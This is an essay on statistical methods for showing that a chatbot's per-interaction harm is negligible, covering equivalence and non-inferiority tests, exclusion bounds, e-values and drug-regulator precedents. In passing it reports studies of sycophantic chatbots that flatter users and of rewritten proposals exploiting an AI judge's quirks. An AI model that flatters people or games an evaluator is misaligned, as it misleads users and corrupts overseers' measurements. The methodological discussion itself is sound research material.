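# Setting a smallest effect size of interest for per-interaction harms of AI systems

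## Why a study that finds no harm has not shown there is none

The smallest effect size of interest is the smallest effect that would matter to a decision. Researchers in medicine and psychology choose one in advance when they want to show that a difference is negligible, because no study can show that a difference is exactly zero. For AI systems such as chatbots, the idea applies to per-interaction harm, which is the average harm that one interaction adds compared with a stated alternative. An interaction is one conversation between a user and the system, unless a study counts something else. Such harms are easy to miss, and even tiny ones can matter because so many people use these systems.

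In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 1,000 adults to use a chatbot every day for four weeks and another 1,000 to carry on as usual without one. Everyone then fills in a depression questionnaire, and the researchers count the people whose scores pass the threshold for a follow-up with a doctor. They find 56 in the chatbot group and 50 in the other. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.55, and the researchers report that the chatbot had no significant effect on depression.

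The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 people per 1,000, in either direction, if the chatbot made no difference and every other assumption behind the analysis held. Here it is 0.55, or 55%, so the data are unsurprising if the chatbot is harmless. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" only when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

But the data would be equally unsurprising if the chatbot were harmful and added 12 cases per 1,000 users. The observed gap of 6 is as far from 12 as it is from zero, so the p-value for that hypothesis is also about 0.55. The 95% confidence interval contains every effect for which the same test gives a p-value above 0.05. Here it runs from 14 fewer cases per 1,000 users to 26 more. The trial therefore provides fairly good evidence against a harm of 40 cases per 1,000, and almost none against a harm of 10.

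Two cautions from *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) apply to this interval. If all the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many studies will contain the true effect, but that does not mean this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. The assumptions can also fail. If the users who felt worst stopped answering the questionnaire, the true harm could be well above 26 per 1,000.

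Researchers make a type I error when they declare an effect that does not exist, and a significance level of 0.05 holds the rate of those errors to 5%. They make a type II error when they fail to detect an effect that does exist. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and it increases with the size of the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group and a background rate of 5%, the invented trial has about a 78% chance of detecting a harm of 30 per 1,000, a 47% chance for 20 per 1,000, and about a 16% chance for 10 per 1,000. Researchers running this trial on a chatbot that pushes one user in a hundred over the threshold would therefore report no significant effect about five times out of six.

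### The maxim, and when it fails

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to calling a trial "negative" when its result was not significant. Their main example was a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

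Altman and Bland also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant effect, so doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Greenland and colleagues point out that five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10, none of them significant, combine to give a p-value of 0.01. In the same way, several studies that each find "no significant harm" from a chatbot could together be good evidence of harm.

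The mistake is still common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. The coding required judgement, and pairs of coders initially disagreed on about a fifth of the statements. The count also includes mild phrases such as "the groups were similar". None of the 599 articles had specified a smallest effect size of interest, so none had a stated threshold to support a claim that any effect was too small to matter. Reporting confidence intervals helps somewhat. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people who see an interval are less likely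 to declare an effect present or absent, though many still overstate how certain the interval is.

Taken literally, the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false. Absence of evidence is strong evidence that something is absent when somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the slogan to an 1895 paper on glaciers, which credits it to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He reasoned that if the sea had once covered the land in question, it would have left traces all over the country, and hardly any had turned up.

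For a trial, that probability is the power. The invented trial gives a non-significant result 95% of the time if the chatbot is harmless, and 22% of the time if it adds 30 cases per 1,000. A non-significant result is therefore about four times as likely without that harm as with it, so someone who began at even odds should now be about 81% confident that a harm of that size is absent. For a harm of 10 per 1,000, the same result raises that confidence only from 50% to 53%.

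Even when a study has high power, researchers still need to look at the estimate, as Greenland and colleagues point out. Suppose chance typically moves a study's estimate by 1 percentage point. The study then has 90% power to detect a harm of 3.24 points. If the researchers observe a harm of 1.7 points, the p-value for "no harm" is 0.09, so the result is not significant. But the p-value for a harm of 3.24 points is 0.12, so the data fit the harm the study was designed to detect better than they fit no harm. The confidence interval would have shown this. An equivalence test formalizes this reading of the interval by checking whether the effect is smaller than a limit chosen beforehand.

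Brewer thinks that an absence of evidence can deserve weight even when researchers had little chance of finding any, because treating it as evidence prompts them to check their assumptions. That seems a fair account of how geologists make progress, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a product is safe. Altman and Bland asked whether a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing about a public health issue, and said that the need for further studies depends on how serious the suspected effect is and how many people it could affect.

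### Two forms of harm

Per-interaction harms take two forms, each with its own unit. One is a small added probability of a serious event. For example, a conversation in which a chatbot gives a wrong dose for a common medicine might raise the user's chance of an emergency admission by one in ten million. The natural measure is the risk difference, which is the probability of the event with the system minus the probability without it. In the invented trial, that is 5.6% minus 5.0%, or 0.6 percentage points. The risk also rises by 12% in relative terms, but you can't tell from the ratio alone how many people are harmed. Doubling a risk adds one case per million people if the original risk was one in a million, but 50,000 if it was one in twenty.

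The other form is a small shift on a continuous scale. A conversation might slightly lower a user's mood, or slightly raise their confidence in a false belief, without causing any event that a doctor could record. Scales differ in length and wording, so researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Suppose the invented trial measured mood from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20 points, and the chatbot users scored 0.4 points lower on average. The shift is 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.07 SD better to 0.11 SD worse.

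SD units make a wide interval easy to recognise on an unfamiliar scale. In a 2016 blog post on equivalence testing, the psychologist Daniel Lakens compares two groups of 90 people whose averages differ by 0.26 points on a scale with an SD of 2. The difference is 0.13 SD, with a p-value of 0.384. The interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.42 SD, so an effect nearly as large as the 0.5 that Lakens cites as "medium" remains possible. However, the size of an effect in SD units depends on who is in the sample. The same 0.4-point drop in mood is 0.02 SD in a varied population and 0.04 SD in a group half as varied.

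A small drop in average mood can also leave more people with very low mood. If mood follows a bell curve and every user moves down by 0.02 SD, the share of people below the original 5th percentile rises to about 5.2%, or two more people per 1,000. Real shifts are unlikely to be so even, and if a few users were badly affected, the same average drop could put many more people below that line.

### Compared with what

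A risk difference and a shift in mood are both measured against a comparator, which is what the user would otherwise have done or used. The comparator in the invented trial was life as usual, with 50 cases per 1,000. Suppose 60 in 1,000 people would have passed the threshold if they had spent the time alone with their thoughts, and 45 in 1,000 if they had spent it with a friend. The chatbot's 56 per 1,000 would then be a benefit of 4 per 1,000 compared with being alone, and a harm of 11 per 1,000 compared with seeing a friend.

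Ben Tappin makes this point in a 2026 essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. One of his examples is a study in *Science* on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. The study concluded that sycophancy was harmful, partly because people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise. The comparison group talked to a non-sycophantic chatbot, which in one experiment was told to regard the user's conduct as morally unacceptable. The separate finding that chatbots affirm users 49% more often than humans do came from a comparison with advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Few people take a quarrel to a non-sycophantic chatbot, an advice columnist or Reddit. They might instead talk to a spouse, who could be at least as flattering, or brood on it alone. Compared with those alternatives, the sycophantic chatbot might look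 harmless or even helpful.

For Tappin, the right comparator depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to replace a model needs to know how the new one compares with the old. Someone who asks what chatbots do to society needs to know what people would be doing without them, and Tappin concedes that the evidence on this is thin. What people would be doing also changes once most of them use chatbots, because the friend a user might have called may be busy with a chatbot too. The law has not settled which comparator to use either. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that lead people to decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines.

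### Per what

The last thing to fix is the unit. Suppose each chatbot user in the invented trial had three conversations a day, with ten messages in each. Over four weeks that comes to 84 conversations and 840 messages per person. The same result can then take any of these forms:

| Unit | Best estimate of added risk | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| User, over four weeks | 6 in 1,000 | 26 in 1,000 |
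| User-week | 1.5 in 1,000 | 6.4 in 1,000 |
| Conversation | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Message | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

Every row describes the same people and the same harm. Anyone who wants the harm to sound small can quote the bottom row, so a claim that an effect is negligible means little without a unit. Measuring harm per conversation also doesn't make the trial more precise. The chatbot group had 84,000 conversations, but the trial's precision depends on the number of people it compared, which was 1,000 in each group.

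Dividing a harm by the number of conversations gives an average that may not describe any actual conversation. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that harms such as emotional dependence build up over repeated use, while each response looks benign. The first fifty conversations might do no harm and the next thirty a good deal. A test of single messages could find no harm every time, so researchers need to follow users over weeks to measure harms of this kind. For these harms, a per-conversation figure is useful only for spreading the measured total over the conversations that produced it.

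A very small risk per conversation can still add up to many serious events. DoNews reported in December 2026, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI. If each of them had one conversation a week, an added risk of one in ten million per conversation would mean about 120 serious events every week. If each message carried that risk instead, and each conversation had ten messages, there would be about 1,200.

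## How equivalence and non-inferiority tests work

An ordinary significance test assumes that the chatbot does no harm, and a small or noisy trial rarely overturns that assumption. Equivalence and non-inferiority tests instead assume that the chatbot does at least as much harm as the margin, δ. To reject this assumption, researchers need a result that would be "surprisingly small" if the harm were that large, as Lakens, Scheel and Isager put it in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (2018). A trial too small to detect anything will therefore usually fail to show that the chatbot is safe.

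Suppose the researchers in the invented chatbot trial had set a margin of 20 extra cases per 1,000 users before they began. They observed a gap of 6. They would now test whether a gap that small would be surprising if the chatbot added 20 cases, rather than whether a gap of 6 would be surprising if the chatbot were harmless.

### One test or two

Let D be the true difference between the chatbot and its comparator, where positive numbers mean the chatbot is worse. Let d be the difference the researchers observe, and let SE be its standard error, which measures how much d typically differs from D by chance.

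The standard equivalence test comes from Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. Schuirmann worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, where the problem was to show that two versions of a drug deliver about the same amount to the blood. Too much can hurt a patient as well as too little, so researchers have two assumptions to reject:

H₀₁: D ≤ −δ

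H₀₂: D ≥ δ

They calculate one statistic for each:

t₁ = (d + δ) / SE

t₂ = (δ − d) / SE

Each statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and one edge of the range from −δ to δ. If both are large enough, researchers reject both assumptions and conclude that D lies inside the range. With a 5% error rate, the threshold is 1.645 in a large study and slightly higher in a small one. Statisticians call this procedure TOST, for two one-sided tests. Running two tests does not raise the error rate above 5%, because both have to succeed. If D is at or beyond one edge, the test against that edge has at most a 5% chance of succeeding by mistake.

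In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) applies an equivalence test to a replication of an experiment that had suggested people make harsher moral judgments after looking at organic food. On a 7-point scale, the 95 people in the control group averaged 5.25, and the 89 who had seen organic food averaged 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 points and a standard error of about 0.13, the two test statistics are 3.14 and 2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replication therefore ruled out a difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction.

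When the outcome is a harm, researchers can usually drop H₀₁. Nobody needs protection from a chatbot that leaves people much less depressed than they would otherwise be. What remains is the non-inferiority test, which has one assumption to reject and one statistic:

H₀: D ≥ δ

t = (δ − d) / SE

Drug regulators use non-inferiority tests, which are one-sided, to assess safety. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), on which consultation closed in May 2026, lists "non-inferior safety" among the things a trial may set out to show. This means that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. A one-sided test needs fewer participants than a two-sided test with the same margin, but a two-sided test makes sense when a shift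 in either direction would be harmful, such as a chatbot moving its users' votes to the left or right.

In the invented trial, d is 6 per 1,000 and SE is about 10, so t is (20 − 6) / 10, or 1.4. The p-value is 0.08, meaning that a chatbot that adds exactly 20 cases per 1,000 would produce a gap of 6 or less about 8% of the time. That is too often by the usual standards, so the researchers have not shown that the harm is below their margin. With a margin of 30 per 1,000, t would have been 2.4 and the p-value 0.008, and the chatbot would have passed.

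### Why high power is not a substitute

Before TOST became standard, drug researchers commonly used what Schuirmann calls the power approach. They ran an ordinary test for a difference. If the result was not significant, and they estimated that the study had at least 80% power to detect a difference of δ, they declared the two drugs equivalent.

Schuirmann shows that the power approach can reward imprecision. Suppose a small study has a margin of 20 units and an observed difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is adequate, so the power approach leads to a conclusion of equivalence. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant, so the power approach no longer supports equivalence, although the data now place the true difference well inside the margin. TOST avoids this problem. With a standard error of 6, it does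 not establish equivalence, because the observed difference is only 1.7 standard errors from the margin and a study of this size requires 1.81. With a standard error of 2, it does, because the distance is 5 standard errors.

The error rate of the power approach is also unpredictable. Many users thought it was 5%, the level at which they tested for a difference, and others thought it was 20%. Schuirmann calculates that the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence can reach 6% in a study of about 12 people and 9.6% in a larger one, and that this maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies the error rate falls almost to zero, because nearly any drug that differs at all from the original then fails the test.

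### Reading the result from a confidence interval

A chatbot passes the non-inferiority test at the 5% level when (δ − d) / SE is at least 1.645, or equivalently when d + 1.645 × SE is at most δ. This sum is the upper end of the 90% confidence interval, so researchers can skip the test and check whether the interval's upper end is at most δ. To pass TOST, the whole interval has to lie between −δ and δ.

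A test with a 5% error rate uses a 90% interval. Such an interval misses the true value 10% of the time, with the true value above it in half of those cases and below it in the other half. A harmful chatbot can look safe only when the true value is above the interval, which happens 5% of the time.

Studies that compare blood levels of a drug across its different versions accept a 5% error rate and so use the 90% interval, as do most equivalence tests in psychology. The European Medicines Agency uses a 95% interval for trials of efficacy and safety, which halves the error rate to 2.5%. It uses the same interval to judge whether a drug is better than its comparator, in which case the whole interval must lie on the favourable side of zero. In the invented trial, the 90% interval ends at 22 extra cases per 1,000 and the 95% interval at 26, so a chatbot with a margin of 24 would pass if judged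 by the 90% interval but fail if judged by the 95% interval.

In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lakens gives an example in which researchers make one group carry heavy boxes and want to show that this does not affect mood by more than half a point. The carriers' mood is 0.32 points lower. With 200 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.498 points lower, just inside the half-point margin, so the result passes. The 95% interval would run to about 0.53, and the result would fail. Researchers therefore need to fix both the margin and the error rate in advance.

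Researchers also need to choose the margin's units. The size of an effect in SD units depends on who is in the sample, so the same drop in mood could be smaller than a margin of 0.1 SD in a varied group and larger than it in a uniform one. Lakens recommends using the scale's own units where possible, partly because setting a margin in SD units means estimating the SD from the same data, which biases the test slightly.

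Reversing the assumption also changes which mistakes are dangerous. A sloppy trial blurs differences between groups, which mostly hurts researchers trying to show that a drug works but helps those trying to show that a product is not much worse. The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity, and warns that a trial without it may be impossible to interpret. If half the people in the chatbot group never opened the chatbot, a harm of 20 per 1,000 among those who did would show up as about 10 per 1,000 across the whole group, and the confidence interval would not account for this dilution.

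### Four possible results

Researchers can run a non-inferiority test and an ordinary test against zero on the same data. The table shows the four combinations of results, using a margin of 20 extra cases per 1,000 and the regulator's 95% interval. The first three rows differ only in trial size.

| People in each group | Cases per 1,000, chatbot and comparison | Extra cases per 1,000 (95% interval) | Different from zero? | Below the margin? |
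|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56 and 50 | 6 (−14 to 26) | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 56 and 50 | 6 (−3 to 15) | Not shown | Yes |
| 20,000 | 56 and 50 | 6 (2 to 10) | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 78 and 50 | 28 (7 to 49) | Yes | Not shown |

The original trial, in the top row, is inconclusive. With 5,000 people in each group, the same gap is good evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin of 20. In the bottom row, the chatbot does cause harm, but the harm may or may not be larger than the margin. If a trial's whole interval lay above 20, the researchers could claim that the harm exceeds the margin. Statisticians call that a minimum effect test.

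With 20,000 people in each group, the result is both statistically significant and, by this margin, negligible. The chatbot almost certainly adds some cases (the p-value is 0.007), and it almost certainly adds fewer than 20 per 1,000. A significant effect can be smaller than the margin because significance concerns only whether an effect exists. Any large enough study will find a significant difference unless the true difference is exactly zero, so the results of very large studies depend heavily on the margin. The margin of 20 per 1,000 was an arbitrary choice. Few would call 6 extra cases per 1,000 negligible if 100 million people used the chatbot, since that would mean 600,000 people.

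For this reason, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to state the margin wherever they state the conclusion, including in the abstract. It also warns against reporting a pass as "no effect" or "similar" results, because the test does not rule out effects smaller than the margin.

### Reporting a bound instead of a verdict

Researchers who have no agreed margin can report the smallest margin at which their data would pass the test. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this exclusion bound is d + 1.645 × SE, the upper end of the 90% interval. The invented trial's exclusion bound is 22 per 1,000. This would reassure readers who think that 30 would matter and 20 would not, but not readers who worry about 10.

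Two AI papers from 2026 report results this way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a newer version of a language model replaces an older one in scoring research proposals. To test whether the versions disagreed because they had different information, Zhang and Yang gave both the same facts about each proposal. Across 128 proposals, this narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 SD (95% interval −0.04 to 0.16). Their exclusion bound is 0.143 SD.

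They do not present this bound as proof of equivalence, because they derived it from the data and did not name a smallest effect of interest beforehand. They also say that readers should treat a result as inconclusive when its bound is larger than any defensible margin. One of their replications, with 33 proposals, has a bound of 0.427 SD, which does not rule out quite large effects.

Zhang and Yang's other caveat, which matters more for harms that build up, is that their bounds do not limit the slow accumulation of smaller effects over repeated generations of a pipeline. In a separate experiment, they tested whether proposals would come to exploit one judge's quirks when another model rewrote them over six rounds using that judge's feedback. They ruled out an exploitative gain of 0.262 SD or more, but gains of 0.10 to 0.25 SD remained possible. If each generation added 0.1 SD and the gains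 did not fade, ten generations would add a full SD, although a test of any single generation could miss the 0.1 SD gain. Similarly, a bound on the harm from one week of using a chatbot does not limit the harm from a year of use.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether language models can detect changes to their internal computations. Ferrara altered the computations in some runs, left others alone, and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that a model's answer ranks an altered run above an unaltered one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was about 50.07%. This small advantage was statistically significant because there were so many pairs. The test excluded advantages larger than 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level, and larger than 0.15 points at a much stricter level.

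Ferrara concludes that the advantage is far too small to be useful, since a score of 50.1% would mean ranking one more case correctly in every thousand. This judgment is reasonable for introspection, but it relies on a smallest effect size of interest that Ferrara chose after the fact. An added one-in-a-thousand risk of a suicide attempt would be very large. An exclusion bound lets researchers postpone choosing a margin, but anyone who uses the bound to make a decision still has to choose one.

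Ferrara's data also show that a tight bound can mislead, because it allows for chance variation between runs but not for debatable decisions about how to score them. The main analysis left out runs in which the model gave no readable answer. When Ferrara counted those runs as showing no sign of tampering, a related measure of the models' ability moved from +0.004 to −0.122, a shift 32 times the size of the original estimate.

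### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

The ordinary test is meaningless if researchers choose δ after seeing the data, because they can always set δ just above the upper end of the interval and the chatbot will pass. Critics have raised the same objection to exclusion bounds. One pointed out that a repeat of the same study would pass the first study's margin only about half the time.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that the objection overlooks the purpose of a bound. If researchers fix the error rate in advance, the true harm will exceed the bound in at most 5% of studies. This is a proper guarantee, and it is more useful to a decision-maker than a pass or fail. In one of their examples, a regulator must recommend how much people should eat of a food that contains an unknown amount of a harmful substance.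 The regulator can work out the damage to public health if the amount is exactly at the bound. For any recommendation, the true damage will be greater than that in at most 5% of studies. The regulator would learn much less from a test of whether the amount is below a single margin.

The guarantee fails if researchers choose the error rate after seeing the data. They may be tempted to do so because a higher error rate gives a smaller bound. In the invented trial, the bound is 29 extra cases per 1,000 at the 1% level, 22 at the 5% level and 19 at the 10% level. A company that wanted to say "fewer than 20" could quote the 10% bound.

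Suppose a chatbot adds 20 cases per 1,000, and its maker plans to claim "fewer than 20" at the strictest of those three levels that the data allow. The maker will be able to make this false claim in 10% of studies, and in half of those it will advertise an error rate of 5% or 1%. Koobs and Koning measure the problem by weighting each false claim by 1 divided by its advertised error rate, so a false claim at the 1% level counts 100, one at 5% counts 20 and one at 10% counts 10. If the advertised rates were accurate, the average weight per study would be at most 1. The maker will claim the 1% level in 1% of studies, the 5% level in another 4% and the 10% level in another 5%, so the average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 + 0.05 × 10, or 2.3.

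Their remedy is the e-value, a measure of evidence that researchers calculate from the data. It can be any number from zero upwards, and its average over many studies would be at most 1 if the harm were δ or more. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the harm is below δ. If the harm is δ or more, the bet makes no money on average. A payout of 20 dollars or more can then happen at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average payout would be above one dollar, so such a payout is strong evidence that the harm is smaller. An e-value of 20 therefore corresponds to an error rate of 5%, and an e-value of 100 to an error rate of 1%. An ordinary test at the 5% level is an all-or-nothing bet that pays 20 dollars if the chatbot passes and nothing otherwise.

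Because the limit of 1 applies to the e-value's average over all possible outcomes, researchers can look at the e-value first and then report the error rate it supports. They can also calculate an e-value for every possible margin. For each error rate, the bound is the smallest margin with a large enough e-value. Koobs and Koning prove that researchers can see all the bounds before choosing which to report, and the average weight of false claims will still be at most 1.

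A simple e-value for the invented trial is the likelihood of the observed gap if the chatbot does no harm, divided by its likelihood if the harm is δ. With a bell-curve approximation, this comes to

e = exp[ δ(δ − 2d) / (2 × SE²) ]

For a margin of 30 per 1,000, e is about 15, so the data support an error rate of about 7%. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.8% for the same margin. The bounds are wider too:

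| Error rate | Bound if researchers fix the error rate in advance | Bound if they may choose it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 per 1,000 | 28 per 1,000 |
| 5% | 22 per 1,000 | 31 per 1,000 |
| 1% | 29 per 1,000 | 37 per 1,000 |

The company can no longer claim "fewer than 20" at any of these levels. E-values give wider bounds, but they are easy to combine. Researchers can multiply the e-values from independent studies, so two trials that each give an e-value of 5 for the same margin have a combined e-value of 25, enough for an error rate of 4%. Some versions also let researchers check the results as often as they like while data arrive, and stop when they choose.

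Koobs and Koning recommend that regulators stop requiring a test against a fixed margin. But they accept that such a test is enough when the decision depends only on whether the harm is above or below one value. Some decisions about AI systems could take that form, such as whether a system is under a limit on harm set by a company or a law. A margin set in advance also prevents a developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that whatever harm the trial failed to exclude is acceptable. E-values keep the stated error rate valid, but they don't determine how much harm is too much. When the developer runs the study, it seems best to record a margin beforehand and report a bound in the results.

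### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about the harm before the trial, and update it with the data. To decide whether an effect is negligible, they can define a range of effects too small to matter, called a region of practical equivalence, and check whether the most credible values after updating all fall inside it. The psychologist John Kruschke proposed this procedure in 2013.

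This method is attractive because it gives a direct answer. If the researchers in the invented trial begin with a flat prior, which treats all sizes of harm as equally plausible, they can say there is a 92% probability that the chatbot adds fewer than 20 cases per 1,000. A confidence interval does not allow such a statement. In practice the two methods often agree. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, they give identical results if the prior is flat and both use intervals of the same width.

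With other priors, the answer can depend heavily on what the researchers believed at the start. If they expected the harm to be near zero, with a bell curve whose SD is 10 cases per 1,000, the probability that the harm is below 20 rises to 99%, but it was already 98% before anyone joined the trial. A prior can be an advantage when it rests on good earlier evidence, but one that a developer chooses to suit its own product can influence the conclusion more than the data do. The textbook recommends checking whether the conclusion survives reasonable changes to the prior. It adds that the usual choices of interval width, such as 95%, have no firm justification in this method, so researchers who want a known error rate have to work it out separately, often by simulation.

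The Bayesian approach needs a margin for the same reason as the other tests. With a smooth prior, the probability that the harm is exactly zero is zero, whatever the data show. Researchers can therefore only calculate the probability that the harm is small, and they have to define "small". With the flat prior, the harm has a 92% probability of being below 20 per 1,000, but only a 66% probability of being below 10.

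## How drug regulators decide how much extra harm to rule out

Drug regulators have for decades defined numerically what counts as a small effect. Most of their written method covers how much of an older drug's benefit a new drug may lose. These rules are fairly precise, but they don't transfer to harms from drugs or, for the same reason, to harms from chatbots.

### How much benefit a new drug may lose

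When a drug already prevents deaths or permanent injury, it is usually unethical to give trial patients a placebo instead. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with the older one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to set the margin for such a trial in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). M1 is the whole effect of the older drug compared with a placebo, estimated from past data. A new drug that falls short of the older one by less than M1 still does some good. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept in their clinical judgement, and it can never exceed M1.

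Because the new trial has no placebo group, researchers must estimate M1 from earlier trials that had one. In the fixed-margin method, they pool those trials, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the older drug's effect, and set M1 at the lower end of the interval in case the best estimate overstates the effect. They then choose M2 and check whether the 95% confidence interval from the new trial excludes a loss as large as M2.

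The FDA's example is reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower limit of 2.1, so M1 was 2.1 points. The FDA wanted any new drug of this kind to keep at least half of that benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points or more above that with streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

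The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an example of the same calculation with rounder numbers. If the interval for the older drug's benefit runs from 10 to 16, the largest possible margin is 10. A margin of 4 then preserves at least (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%, of the benefit.

This reasoning assumes that the older drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which regulators call the constancy assumption. If the older drug has stopped working, a new drug can match it and still be useless. The FDA faced a version of this problem with the clot-dissolving drugs. Deaths after heart attacks were falling even among patients on placebo, so a fixed benefit of 2.1 points became harder to believe, and the agency switched to ratios. A later drug, tenecteplase, was compared with alteplase, which cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo. To keep half of that reduction,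 a drug's risk could be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo. Tenecteplase could therefore have up to 0.89 / 0.78, or 1.14, times the death rate of alteplase. The upper limit in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved tenecteplase.

The choice of M2 is less scientific than a precise number can make it seem. By convention, M2 is usually half of M1 in trials of heart drugs and 10 to 15 percentage points in trials of antibiotics, which have much larger effects. The FDA acknowledges that one reason for the heart-drug convention is that a stricter M2 would usually make a trial too large to run, even where doctors might prefer the stricter M2.

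### Why harm needs a different argument

A margin of 1.05 percentage points in the death rate is large, because it does not rule out about ten more deaths per 1,000 patients than with the older drug. Regulators could accept it because M1 guaranteed that a drug that passed would still save more lives than no treatment.

There is no M1 for harm. Suppose researchers compare a diabetes drug with a placebo to find out whether it causes heart attacks. The placebo doesn't protect the heart, so regulators can't set the limit by requiring the new drug to preserve, say, 60% of a protective effect. The only natural limit is zero extra heart attacks, which no trial can demonstrate, so someone has to decide how many would be acceptable. Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot has the same problem.

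The FDA's 2016 guidance says it makes no recommendations about safety. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (October 2025) covers safety briefly. The agency asks for a clinical justification of the margin, such as "an acceptable increase in risk", based on knowledge of the disease and on patients' experiences, but does not suggest how large an increase is acceptable or how to work that out. The agency's web page still labelled the guideline a draft in August 2026, and the agency's work plan for 2026 to 2028, the *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025), gives no date for finishing it.

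The two agencies also differ on whether a product's advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says that a larger M2 may be reasonable if the new drug turns out to have an important advantage, for example in safety. The EMA won't let a company widen the margin at the planning stage on the basis of advantages it only expects. The company can try to prove the advantage in the same trial, and regulators will then weigh it against any loss. The European rule seems better for AI developers. A company may believe that its chatbot relieves loneliness, but that belief is a poor reason to tolerate more depression until somebody has measured the relief.

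### The diabetes rule

The FDA once set a numerical limit on the extra harm it would accept from diabetes drugs, and applied it for more than a decade. Regier, Venkat and Close (2016), in *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight*, explain that until 2008 the agency approved these drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar. The trials typically lasted six months and often excluded people with heart disease. Schnell, Rydén and colleagues (2016), in *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, note that only a few studies had looked at the drugs' effects on the heart.

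In 2007, researchers pooled 43 fairly small trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found 43% more heart attacks (p = 0.03) and 64% more cardiovascular deaths (p = 0.06, not quite significant) among patients who took it. Congress opened an investigation, and many people accused the FDA of failing to protect the public. In July 2008 the agency's advisers voted 14 to 2 to recommend a long-term cardiovascular safety trial, or equivalent evidence, for every new drug that lowers blood sugar.

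The FDA issued the rule that December, in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). The rule used the risk ratio, which is the risk of a major cardiovascular event with the drug divided by the risk without it. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for this ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to run another trial after launch to show that it was below 1.3. If the upper end was already below 1.3 before approval, the company usually didn't need the later trial.

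The FDA's guidance doesn't explain how it derived the limits of 1.8 and 1.3. They make some sense given the 43% increase in risk alleged for rosiglitazone, because that is a ratio of 1.43, which falls between them. If a drug is harmless, a trial needs about 120 cardiovascular events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. A drug with a true ratio of 1.43 would have roughly a one in four chance of meeting the 1.8 limit in a trial with 120 events, but well under a 1% chance of meeting the 1.3 limit in a trial with 610. The rule therefore allowed some dangerous drugs onto the market for a while so that all the others would not have to wait for the larger trial to finish.

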